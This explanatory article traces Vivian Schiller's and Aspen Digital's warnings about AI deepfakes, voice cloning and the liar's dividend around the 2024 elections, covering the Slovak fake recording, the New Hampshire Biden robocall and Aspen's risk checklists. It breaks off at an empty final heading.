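# Vivian Schiller's warnings about generative AI, deepfakes and the 2024 elections

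## Schiller's first warnings in 2023

Vivian Schiller is an American media executive who led Aspen Digital, the technology and media program of the Aspen Institute, from January 2020 into 2026. In 2023, a year before the US presidential election, she began warning about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short request. Such tools make it cheaper to deceive voters, but Schiller worried more that the public would become so used to fakes that it would no longer believe genuine evidence.

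The Aspen Institute's *Vivian Schiller* biography lists posts as head of CNN's documentary division, general manager of NYTimes.com, president and chief executive of the public radio network NPR, chief digital officer of NBC News and global chair of news at Twitter. She had therefore run newsrooms that would have to check the fakes and worked at a platform that would spread them. She had also seen the harm a recording can do to an institution, having resigned from NPR in March 2011 after the activist James O'Keefe secretly taped one of its fundraisers disparaging the Tea Party movement. The Aspen Institute created her job there by combining its programs on communications, cybersecurity and cities (Aspen Institute, 2019). The *Our Team* page of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds AI projects for social causes, now lists Schiller as chief executive, and the Aspen Cyber Summit's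 *2026 Agenda* for November lists Konstanze Frischen as Aspen Digital's acting executive director.

### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and cloned voices

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake misleads without AI, for example by cropping a photograph, splicing a speech or mislabelling real footage. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, spread one of each during Slovakia's 2023 election campaign. He first circulated a video that supposedly showed US soldiers near a bridge in Bratislava. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that they were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace, as Karin Kőváry Sólymos reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (2023). Marček later shared the AI-made recording that people outside Slovakia remember the election for.

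Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's law-review article *Deep Fakes* (2019) describes the technique behind many early deepfakes, which uses two competing neural networks. The generator produces a sample that imitates real recordings, the discriminator assesses the imitation, and the generator adjusts and tries again, repeatedly. Good results still took work at that stage. A New York Times reporter trying to put his face on the actor Chris Pratt's body fed an app 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, but the result was only semi-realistic. To get a convincing video, he had to enlist someone experienced in blending faces into footage. By 2023, the public could generate synthetic images by typing a sentence.

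Audio is easier to fake than video. A fake video has to get the lips, eyes, lighting and head movements right and in step with the sound, and most people quickly notice when a face looks wrong. Fake audio only has to match a voice. Crackling can pass for a bad phone line, and listeners expect a secret recording to sound poor. Politicians and broadcasters also leave hours of speech online for software to learn from. Checking a recording is hard as well. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who handled the Slovak recording, told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-made audio. He consulted outside experts and pointed to passages where the intonation sounded unnatural.

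### The liar's dividend

Most of the harms in Chesney and Citron's catalogue work the same way. Somebody makes a fake, and people come to believe in an event that never happened. The harm they named the liar's dividend runs in the opposite direction. It is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

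1. Someone produces real audio or video of a person doing wrong.
2. The public has learned, from news stories and from experts' warnings, that software can fake such material convincingly.
3. Listeners cannot tell a real recording from a good fake by ear, so their general suspicion attaches to the real one just as easily.
4. The accused person calls the recording a deepfake, which costs nothing and requires no technology.
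5. Supporters, who would rather not believe the accusation, now have a respectable reason not to.

Chesney and Citron say that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, which puts anyone who warns about them, including Schiller, in an uncomfortable position. They also describe a more expensive version, in which the liar fabricates counter-evidence. This is risky if someone can expose the forgery, but less so when the press is not watching and the accuser cannot afford forensic help.

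In a hypothetical mayoral race, a developer's assistant records a candidate promising a building permit in return for a donation, nine days before the vote. The recording is real. Twenty years ago the candidate could have confessed, complained about missing context or attacked the assistant. Now the candidate can also claim that the recording is AI-generated. To refute this, a local paper has to obtain the original file, persuade the assistant to speak on the record and hire an audio expert, who may offer only a probability. That could easily take a week. The candidate only needs voters to conclude that nobody can tell whether the recording is real, because those who were leaning towards the candidate will then vote as they had planned. If the paper spent the summer teaching its readers about cloned voices, the excuse will sound more plausible.

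The excuse should work less well when other evidence backs up the recording. In 2018 someone doctored a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, to show González tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Chesney and Citron write that journalists could debunk the fake quickly because they were paying attention and the genuine image was already in wide circulation, though many people believed the fake anyway. A private conversation between two people usually has no public original for comparison.

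Chesney and Citron expected the damage to spread beyond individual scandals. They argued that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent, and authoritarian leaders benefit. Their 2019 forecast rested on argument and on older psychological research about how people treat unwelcome facts. Experiments that directly tested the liar's dividend came later.

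### The conversation with Sigal Samuel

Schiller raised much the same worry in a conversation with Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, which Aspen Digital wrote up as *What Impact Will AI Really Have?* (2023) on 26 October. Schiller said journalists' immediate task when fake images appear is to "very quickly get on those images and fact check them." The bigger risk, Schiller said, is that once people get used to how much fake material is around, "they will stop believing anything they see," including legitimate photographs. Schiller warned that when distrust becomes so pervasive that people give up, it becomes "a tool for autocrats" who want to discredit the press.

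Schiller's answer to that bigger risk was to make the media more resilient "so people can learn which sources they can trust." People would then judge the publisher rather than the recording. A reader who cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one may still know which newspaper checks its stories and corrects its mistakes. In principle, this lets people rely on an outlet they trust without suspecting every recording. But the remedy is slow, and it is weak where few people trust any outlet to begin with.

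Other experts that year emphasized different risks. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said in a December story in Fortune (2023) that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation", though he admitted that he could not prove it. If few fakes turned up, his prediction would be wrong, but Schiller's could still be right, because people can lose faith in real evidence merely by believing that fakes are everywhere.

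Schiller was less alarmed in the rest of the conversation. She called artificial intelligence "a ridiculously broad term" for technologies that go back decades, and said the public could now suddenly use generative AI. She thought AI would certainly affect jobs, but that not all of the effects would be bad and new categories of work would appear. Writers and artists faced "a lot of risk", she said, although AI-written text often sounds right while being full of made-up claims.

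Schiller agreed that rules to slow AI development were necessary but urged care, because lawmakers who rush to stop an immediate problem can easily ignore the downstream effects. She also thought that existing law already covered a good deal, including abusive bias and discrimination: "We don't necessarily need new laws". She was "not ready to worry" yet about artificial general intelligence, a then-hypothetical AI with the full range of human reasoning. She said that people who worried about it were skipping over problems already present, such as a polluted information ecosystem, discrimination at scale and workers without training. She expected those problems to matter in the next three to five years, a period ending between late 2026 and late 2028.

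Aspen Digital's write-up mentions neither elections nor audio, although a fake recording had appeared during a national campaign four weeks earlier. Aspen Digital addressed elections directly when it launched its AI Elections Initiative for the 2024 presidential race.

### The Slovak recording

Slovakia elected its parliament on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording began to circulate of a conversation that never took place between Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. According to the press-freedom group IPI, Šimečka's voice described buying votes in Roma villages and how much money Tódová had supposedly received to influence the election. The far-right Republika party posted a milder fake in which Šimečka appeared to plan to raise the price of beer, as Levine and Savoia noted in *Slovakia's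 election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*.

The forgery was unpolished, with poor-quality sound over a still picture with subtitles. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová said that it seemed "silly and ridiculous" when she first heard it, and that she thought no one could possibly believe it.

Kőváry Sólymos reconstructed how it moved on 28 September:

| Time | What happened |
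|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwards it to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Marček posts it on two personal Facebook accounts |
| 15:45 | AFP starts checking it |
| About 16:00 | Slovak police publish a warning about AI-made recordings |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

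This is close to the fast fact-checking that Schiller would call for a few weeks later, and it shows how little time there is to do it. AFP took about six hours, and Facebook flagged the video the same day. By then the recording had been public for nearly ten hours. It had also arrived during the 48-hour moratorium before the vote, when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent about the election, which restricted the people best placed to debunk it. *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, also relayed that the rules on manipulated media at Meta, Facebook's owner, covered faked video but not faked audio.

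Harabin's Telegram post of the audio drew about 13,000 views and Marček's Facebook posts about 50,000. In The Dial, Barca put the total audience at more than 100,000 people on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. The Facebook figure is about 3 percent of Slovakia's roughly 3.5 million Facebook users. Levine and Savoia wrote that "millions" heard the two fakes, far more than AFP counted anywhere. Nobody could count the private Telegram chats or the chain emails that carried the audio with a transcript.

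The recording's maker remains unknown. Harabin had forwarded the file from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further back. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to rig the election for Progressive Slovakia. Daniel Milo, who headed the Slovak interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, saw similarities between that accusation and the recording but said he could not prove a connection.

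Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, and some journalists asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this explanation leaves out most of what happened. Many distrustful Fico supporters would not cooperate with pollsters, so the polls probably understated his vote, which would explain the apparent swing without a deepfake. Pro-Kremlin outlets had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half the population already believed disinformation about election manipulation, so for them the recording mostly confirmed what they thought.

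That argument is stronger against the idea that the fake converted large numbers of Šimečka's voters than against the possibility that it got some of Fico's own supporters out to vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its own analysis speculative for lack of data. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves warn against assuming that the fake had no effect, since it spread through channels that researchers cannot easily see and prominent politicians shared it. Most likely, the fake did not decide the election, though nobody has measured its effect on the vote.

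An objection by De Nadal and Jančárik also applies to Schiller's warning. They say the fear that seeing will no longer be believing rests on the assumption that recordings used to be proof on their own. In their view, people have always had to work to turn footage into accepted evidence, and AI gives them new things to dispute. This makes the warning somewhat less dramatic, but the liar's dividend requires only a new and plausible excuse for disputing a recording. People were already using that excuse in the autumn of 2023. Michael Colborne, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Kőváry Sólymos that people were rejecting material as AI-made "with no proof".

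## The case Schiller and Aspen Digital made in early 2024

At the start of 2024 Aspen Digital launched its AI Elections Initiative, a program to link election officials, technology companies, news media and civil society before the November vote. Its staff had prepared by interviewing more than 60 experts from those fields and from universities. The diagnosis in Aspen Digital's *A new effort to strengthen US election resilience*, the launch statement, was that the people who would have to deal with AI-made deception were working in silos. The interviews produced nine risks, which Aspen Digital published without ranking them or putting odds on any:

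| Risk | What Aspen Digital expected |
|---|---|
| Siloed expertise | The groups that had to respond were not talking to each other enough |
| Public susceptibility | Some communities would fall for fakes, and others would stop trusting genuine information |
| Platform readiness | Some platforms had cut their safety staff, and closed messaging services might carry much of the AI content |
| Slow-moving policy | No comprehensive federal rules before the election, and state rules that varied |
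| High-quality fakes | Both software and ordinary people would struggle to spot deepfakes |
| Speed and scale | Large amounts of content, made and spread quickly at low cost |
| Targeting | Messages tuned to a language group, a neighborhood or a single person |
| Automated harassment | More abuse, and more specific abuse, of election officials and civic leaders |
| Cybersecurity | AI-written code could make malware attacks on election systems worse |

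The first four are more about the country than the technology, and they are the ones that a program built around meetings had some chance of changing.

In January 2024, Aspen Digital and the Knight Foundation gathered civil society groups. In February, Aspen Digital worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State to brief state election officials, and in March it held a summit at Columbia University. Anya Schiffrin, who teaches at Columbia, attended an Aspen event in Miami in January and later called it a wake-up call. The organizers told guests that audio deepfakes would be a real threat in the United States and that vote counting would be an especially risky moment.

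### The joint interview

Aspen Digital also published an interview with Schiller and two colleagues, with each speaker labelled. Josh Lawson, Aspen Digital's director of AI and democracy, was a former election lawyer who had worked on elections at Meta. Tom Latkowski was a Google public policy fellow. Most of the specific predictions came from Lawson.

Schiller said the fakes would arrive when trust in civic institutions, the political system and traditional media was at a record low. Partisan national media was still growing, while local news had collapsed over the previous 15 years, so people had few places to check a claim about their own town. In response, she said, the initiative had to make sure that officials, companies, journalists and civil society were "all talking to one another."

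Lawson was fairly relaxed about fakes of presidential candidates because he expected journalists and rival campaigns to debunk them quickly. In the big races he worried more about the liar's dividend, which he thought could leave confused voters relying on gut instinct. Schiller raised the same problem, saying that AI had already served "as an excuse to discount real (but embarrassing) issues" in elections abroad. Lawson also worried about local races, people who do not speak English, text messages that no fact-checker sees, decoy news sites, and a flood of inflammatory material during unrest or a disputed count. He did not expect reliable detection tools before the election.

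Latkowski was the most hopeful of the three. He thought AI could lower the barriers to civic education and make public services work better, which would help people trust democracy.

Lawson wanted voters eventually to treat deepfakes like spam: "around, annoying, but not alarming." But people cope with spam by letting a filter catch most of it and distrusting whatever comes from strangers. Lawson thought there would be no dependable filter for deepfakes in 2024, which left only the distrust that Schiller feared. He too warned against letting healthy skepticism "snowball into broad distrust of facts." He advised promoting credible sources and encouraging people to verify claims, which is hard to do in a town that has lost its newspaper.

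### Where Schiller's figures came from

Schiller said that just 4% of Americans "have faith in our system." The number almost certainly comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Dismal Views of the Nation’s Politics* (2023). In that survey, 4% said the political system was working extremely or very well, 23% said somewhat well, and 72% said not too well or not at all well. Also 4% had a lot of confidence in the system's future, while about a third had some and 63% had little or none. "Faith" seems closer to the second question, and if "some confidence" counts as faith, the share is more than a third.

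That is still a bleak result, but neither question was about whether people trusted the vote count or believed the recordings they heard. Pew also found that trust in the federal government had been low for nearly two decades, since long before anyone could clone a voice with AI. This supports Schiller's description of the conditions, but it also means that nobody can simply attribute a later drop in trust to AI.

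Her second figure was that the year's elections would "decide the leadership for more than 4 billion people." This was accurate as a count of residents, including children, though a listener could easily hear it as a turnout figure. PBS's *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation* also counted residents, saying that the countries holding national elections were home to half the planet's population. Other sources described the residents as voters. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) wrote of four billion people preparing to participate, and Hsu and Myers (2024), in *Elections and Disinformation Are Colliding Like Never Before in 2024*, wrote that "around half of the global population, by some estimates" would vote. *IGP and Aspen Digital Summit Addresses Threat of AI on Global Elections* (2024), an account of the March summit by Columbia's Institute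 of Global Politics, gave a figure of roughly 2 billion voters in 80 countries.

The third figure is the weakest. Schiller said that "one report" had found a 40% increase in disinformation before Taiwan's presidential election in January. She did not name the report, and its origin is unclear. The research organization Taiwan AI Labs did report a surge in the days before the vote, according to Chung's *AI Labs reports surge in disinformation*. Analysts at another Taiwanese group, Doublethink Lab, told reporters that manipulation from China was increasing but hard to separate from genuine public opinion, according to Taiwan News.

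Any percentage here depends heavily on what the monitors count and over what period. Taiwan's National Security Bureau later said that false or biased items from China had risen 60% in 2024, to 2.16 million. The bureau called them "pieces of controversial information", and AP's *Taiwan says China is redoubling efforts to undermine democracy with disinformation* (2025) pointed out that it didn't define the term. None of these counts measures how many people believed an item. Schiller was reassuring about Taiwan, saying it had held a free and fair election anyway, helped by active efforts to counter the Chinese operations.

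### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters answered calls from a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It called Republican efforts to draw Democrats into their primary "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

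The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, pieced together how it happened from emails, texts and an interview with the man responsible, Steve Kramer. Kramer was a political consultant who had done work for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primaries. He said that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the sequence:

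1. At 8:57 on Saturday morning Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. By 10:13 he had two versions back in a cloned Biden voice, which the magician had made with software from the company ElevenLabs.
2. Kramer looked through campaign finance filings for a local number to display on the recipients' phones. He chose one belonging to the household of a former state Democratic chair, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.
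3. He sent the recording, the number and a list of likely Democratic voters to a telemarketing firm, with instructions to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and to leave the message on answering machines too.
4. By 7:12 the firm had placed 9,581 calls.

In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a federal district judge in New Hampshire later put the total at about 10,000 calls, "and perhaps significantly more". The voice cost $150. Kramer said he spent another $500 sending the calls, according to Reuters' *Consultant fined $6m for Biden fake robocalls*. The total was $650, or about seven cents a call. Fake robocalls are older than generative AI, and a good impressionist could have read the same script, but Kramer would have had to find one who was willing. With the software, he had his recording in a little over an hour.

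At about 6:17 a man who had just received the hoax call rang the displayed number and reached the former party chair, who knew nothing about it. Ten more calls had come in by about eight o'clock. The former chair left a restaurant to start correcting the message and reported it to the state attorney general the next morning. The White House confirmed the same day that the recording was fake.

It took a month to find the person behind the call. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Kramer has said he meant the call as a wake-up call about AI, "my one good deed this year." That is hard to reconcile with what he did before he was identified. The morning after the calls, he texted the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and he later told him that nobody could trace the call.

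Nobody measured how many people stayed home because of it. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won as a write-in candidate.

Within three weeks, on 8 February, the FCC confirmed that an existing law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covers AI-generated voices. The law still lets a caller use an AI voice if the person called has agreed to it beforehand. But many people took the ruling as a ban, and *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, reported that the agency had ruled such calls illegal.

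In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Its investigators had verified 3,000 of the calls, and the agency charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the offense was so serious. The law Kramer broke forbids misleading numbers whatever the call contains, so this fine would have had no basis if he had displayed his own number, however convincing the fake Biden voice was. Lingo Telecom, one of the companies that carried the calls, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

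In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer argued the primary was a meaningless straw poll, and that the voter suppression law did not apply, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. These arguments depended on the unusual circumstances of one primary and give little indication of how a jury would treat a cloned voice in a general election.

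In a civil suit, however, a federal court found in November 2025 that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on robocalls and two state laws, and permanently barred him from making similar calls nationwide, according to the League of Women Voters, which had sued him. Kramer never appeared, so the court ruled by default, without testing the evidence at trial. He told reporters he would not pay the $22,500 the court awarded to three voters, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, and he had already told AP he would not pay the FCC.

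Before the 2026 midterms, Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers reach cellphones without prior consent, including with AI voices. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned that approval could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the agency was considering the request in early October. A spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on it, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

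### Fakes that few outsiders would see

Biden was easy to defend against the fake call because reporters covered it within hours, his press secretary could deny it from a White House podium, and confused voters who called the displayed number reached someone who knew it was false. Those protections are missing in Lawson's scenarios.

He described one of them to NPR in February 2024, a form of hyperlocal voter suppression, which uses false messages about when, where or how to vote to keep people in a small area or group from voting. The sender starts with a list of voters and their phone numbers, which political consultants like Kramer already have. Software matches each voter to a real polling place and writes a message saying that it has moved. The message arrives as a text, or as a call from a synthetic voice that can answer questions. A voter who believes it goes to the wrong building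 and perhaps gives up. Lawson thought that live conversations with a synthetic voice would probably be possible before the November election.

AI does the tailoring here, since one person could not plausibly hold thousands of separate conversations. But as Kramer's calls illustrate, a message to 50 people may stay hidden but will rarely change a result, while one to 10,000 soon reaches somebody who complains. The method makes most sense in a very close contest, and Lawson stressed that small changes in turnout in a few places often decide even the biggest races.

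Lawson worried that language-based influence operations would target people who do not speak English. These campaigns use AI translation to spread falsehoods among speakers of a particular language. A propagandist used to need a fluent writer for each language, and clumsy grammar could expose the deception. Now a propagandist can write a false story about, say, new identity checks at polling stations, use software to translate it into good Vietnamese, and post it in a community's group chats, where relatives pass it on. English-speaking fact-checkers may never see the story, and a correction in English may never reach the people who read it. But the sender still needs access to those chats, and an election office can use the same tools to translate its corrections.

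A fake in a race that no reporter covers fits Schiller's argument best. "It's about your local mayor's race," Lawson told NPR. Someone could clone a candidate's voice from recordings of council meetings and post a damaging clip in a neighborhood group a few days before the vote. The candidate would deny it, but voters would have only the candidate's word, because the paper that would have called an audio expert closed years ago. By the time anyone checked, the election would be over. The clip would reach few people by national standards, but a local candidate also needs far fewer votes to win. Because no reporter would be there to record such fakes, a low count in these places would be weak evidence that fakes were rare.

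### Schiller at Columbia

Schiller made the case herself in a speech on 28 March 2024, at the summit that Aspen Digital held with Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. She raised several of the dangers that Lawson described in the joint interview. She said that language tools could mislead minority communities, that audio tools could imitate a candidate or an election official to discourage people from voting, and that fake images and videos could deceive the public at critical moments.

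Schiller then turned to people who are not fooled, saying that everyday people might "simply stop believing anything they see", or anything they hear, and that this was "more terrifying than anything else I can think of." The machine-made transcript from Aspen Digital (2024) and a second automatic one agree on these words. Five months earlier, she had told Sigal Samuel that the same prospect was the bigger risk, but her language was now much stronger. She again tied this loss of trust to autocrats, and offered no new evidence that general disbelief was growing.

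The rest of the speech was more hopeful. Schiller said AI had tremendous potential for good and that Americans had adapted to disruptive technologies before. She asked the audience to resist becoming "a suspicious and stubborn people" and to insist that "the truth is knowable and worth knowing." In its write-up, the Aspen Institute (2024) quoted her only on the country's ability to adapt and left out the passage about terror.

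Later that afternoon Schiller moderated a panel with Yasmin Green of Google's Jigsaw unit, David Agranovich of Meta and Clint Watts, who ran Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center. Watts's team tracked Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations and had spent nine months looking at how they used AI. He said the most effective Russian technique of recent months was posting a picture with a real news organization's logo on it, which needed no AI. Deepfake videos had mostly failed, he said, because when many people watch one in public, somebody recognizes the original footage and posts it. He argued that people are easier to fool when they are alone with a message, particularly if it is audio and they do not know the speaker well. He therefore worried more about a fake of an unknown poll worker than a fake of a presidential candidate.

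Schiller agreed. She said a spectacular deepfake of a major presidential candidate was "unlikely to have huge impact", and that she was worried about "the stuff that you can't see, because it's on messaging platforms." Her view of spectacular deepfakes is milder in tone than her morbid speech but consistent with it, since even a fake that fools nobody can add to the general suspicion.

Her remark also makes the warning harder to check. Watts could say that public deepfakes had failed because his team had watched it happen. Nobody has a comparable view of private messages, so the claim that they are more dangerous rested mainly on reasoning about how people behave when no one is there to correct them. Schiller then asked Agranovich what Meta was doing about WhatsApp, its encrypted messaging service.

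## What companies, officials and newsrooms were asked to do

Schiller asked how Meta could keep fakes from spreading through WhatsApp messages that it cannot read. According to Aspen Digital's transcript, Agranovich said that users could report scams and disinformation, and that the app could check for a watermark, a signal embedded in AI-made content so that software can identify it. Neither would require "someone in the middle" to inspect the message.

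### How a watermark gets through encryption

On an encrypted service, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. A watermark survives encryption because it is part of the picture or sound itself. An image generator makes tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that the right software can recognize. After the recipient's phone unscrambles the picture, the app on that phone finds the pattern and shows a label, so Meta never has to see the picture.

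Agranovich described this as a possible future, and it would depend on all AI companies adopting watermarking standards. Someone who wants to fool voters can pick a generator that adds no watermark, or run an open model and disable the code that adds one. Cropping, heavy compression or photographing a screen may damage a watermark, and cheapfakes have none to begin with. The columnist Parmy Olson warned in the Butler Eagle's *If AI wrecks democracy, we may never know* (2024) that Meta's "Made with AI" labels may lead people to assume that everything without a label is real.

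Text is harder to mark than images. A language model chooses each next word, or piece of a word, by probability. As Mike Masnick explains on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, a company can mark text by tilting those choices very slightly, and Anthropic published details of such a system in August 2026. The tilt is detectable only as a statistical pattern over many words, so a twenty-word text message about a polling place provides very little evidence of it.

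Watermarks also do little to prove that a recording is genuine. A real recording has no AI watermark, but neither does a fake from a generator that doesn't add one, so a candidate can still dismiss the real one as AI-made. With signed metadata, such as the industry standard C2PA, a camera or publisher attaches a record of where a file came from, and software can check whether anyone has altered the file. But a secret phone recording of a candidate is unlikely to carry such a record.

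More than two years after the Columbia panel, ordinary users still had no reliable way to identify AI-generated media. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

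### Slowing messages down

Schiller challenged Agranovich's answer, saying there were certainly things Meta could do "to keep these kinds of messages from going viral even while protecting encryption." She named no specific measures and, with time running short, turned to Google.

The obvious candidate is a limit on forwarding, which WhatsApp already had. Each message carries a count of how many times it has been forwarded. Past a threshold, the app lets a user forward the message to only one chat at a time. If one person in each chat forwards a message to five new chats, the fourth round of forwarding alone reaches 625 chats, compared with one chat under the limit. People can get around this by forwarding repeatedly or copying the text, but most won't bother, and the delay gives fact-checkers some time. The limit also slows true messages, including corrections.

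Forwarding limits don't help against a sender who contacts every target directly. Lawson told Olson that companies had to shift their attention from "virality to variety." Software can word the same falsehood in thousands of ways, so no single version is forwarded often enough to reach a limit. Lawson also wanted WhatsApp to explicitly ban interference with voting, as Facebook and Instagram did. WhatsApp's rules prohibited deliberate deception and illegal activity only in vague terms. A Meta spokesman said the company would enforce those rules against voter suppression, but Lawson thought it needed a specific rule before it could look for abuse on WhatsApp's broadcast channels.

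### Shared warnings and unanswered questions

The Columbia panel was more convincing on cooperation between companies. Watts recalled that when he warned technology companies about Russian election interference ten years earlier, they told him he was an idiot. He said his team now exchanged data with Google and Meta all the time. Agranovich said this mattered because one Russian operation had used 300 platforms, so a company that removes only the accounts on its own service leaves most of such an operation running.

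Yasmin Green said Google's chatbot, Gemini, now declined to answer election questions and sent people to Google Search instead. She admitted that a non-answer was a "pretty crappy feeling" for the user. The policy stops Gemini from inventing a polling place, and Schiller noted that it sends people to something more reliable. But it protects only people who ask Gemini, and does nothing about false messages they have already received from others.

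### Three checklists

In June 2024 the initiative's Advisory Council published three Aspen Digital risk checklists, each listing actions for five groups. They are *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression*, *Language-Based Influence Operations* and *Deepfaked Public Figures*, which covers celebrities and election officials as well as candidates.

| Who should act | Hyperlocal voter suppression | Language-based influence operations | Deepfaked public figures |
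|---|---|---|---|
| Election officials | Publicize voting rules early, use .gov addresses, prepare a rapid-response plan | Translate official information, check any AI translation, get to know community leaders | Verify phone instructions that seem to come from a superior; plan for fakes of election staff |
| Social media platforms | Give officials a direct channel for reporting false claims; look for falsehoods that never go viral | Make detection and enforcement work across languages | Label likely fakes; share warning signs with other platforms and, where permitted, the government |
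| Messaging services | Explicitly ban local voter suppression; consider limits on posting rates and new accounts | Monitor open threads for interference; send election notices in the user's language | Prepare a crisis plan; offer reliable news in the app |
| AI companies | Link voting questions to official sources; look for requests for many versions of a voting message | Give equivalent election answers in every language; plan for spikes in translation requests | Reject requests to alter images of public figures; take reports from trusted partners |
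| News media and civil society | Tell voters that false messages may be personal and may arrive by text or phone | Warn smaller language communities; translate trustworthy material | Avoid telling people to spot fakes by eye; line up forensic experts |

The Council's advice about spotting fakes comes closest to Schiller's own concern. The Council warned that, because AI keeps improving, campaigns that rely on people's skill at spotting fakes could "promote unhealthy suspicion or overwhelm people". It suggested telling voters to ignore anything that doesn't come from a real news site or an election office. Schiller gave much the same advice in 2023, when she said to learn which sources to trust.

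Schiller led the organization behind the checklists, but the Council wrote them. Its chairs were Alondra Nelson, Klon Kitchen and Kim Wyman. Aspen Digital's list of 33 other members includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Hugging Face, as well as academics such as Danielle Citron and leaders of civil rights groups. Nobody on it was identified as working for Meta or X. The company staff presumably knew what their systems could do, but they were also helping to decide how much to ask of their employers. Many of the requests to companies begin with "consider", "review" or "evaluate", and none includes a deadline or a number, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether a company had carried them out.

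### A false text in Spanish

Suppose that on the Saturday before an election, Spanish speakers in one neighborhood get a text saying that their polling place, an elementary school, has flooded and that they should vote at a library across town. The school is dry and will open as planned. The Council didn't arrange its actions in a sequence, but a sensible one would be:

1. A voter who receives the text looks up the polling place on the county's .gov site and reports the message to the election office.
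2. The office confirms that the school will open. It posts a correction in Spanish and English, with the right address at the top.
3. Staff call the local Spanish-language radio station, newspapers and community leaders they already know. These people pass the correction, with the .gov link, into the group chats where the false message is circulating.
4. The office sends the exact wording to messaging services and social media platforms. They search for variants as well as copies and suspend the accounts responsible.
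5. If the trail leads to an AI model, its maker looks for a user who requested hundreds of Spanish messages about a closed school, and cuts that user off. Its chatbot should meanwhile give people who ask in Spanish the same official link that it gives people who ask in English.

The election office goes first because only it can say with authority that the school will be open. It can publish the correct address without knowing who sent the text or whether AI wrote it. Finding the sender can take weeks, as the New Hampshire robocall showed.

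Most of the work has to happen before that Saturday. An office that has no Spanish-speaking contacts will not find them over a weekend. Step 1 is the weakest because none of the other steps starts until somebody complains. The Council also did not give phone carriers their own entry, though ordinary text messages travel over their networks.

### Warning people in advance

At the Aspen Ideas Festival that June, Schiller moderated a panel on how to "inoculate" voters against bogus content. The festival's *The First AI Elections* (2024) lists the speakers as Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister; Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's secretary of state; and Ginny Badanes, who ran Microsoft's Democracy Forward program and sat on the Advisory Council. The organizers credited Tang with successfully safeguarding Taiwan's January election.

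Tang calls the Taiwanese approach prebunking. Before a fake appears, officials tell people what kind to expect and how someone would make it. Tang has described recording a deepfake demonstration as early as 2022 to show the public how easy it was. A person who has been told to expect a false story about rigged counting may recognize it, and officials don't have to respond to a rumor that has already been spreading for a day.

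Prebunking works best against lies that are easy to predict. An election office can say in October that somebody will probably claim a polling place has closed, but it can't warn people about a particular invented conversation. Advance warnings can also make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Warnings are safer when they give people something to do, such as checking their polling place on the county's site. Taiwan's free election is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the warnings helped.

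### What the companies promised in Munich

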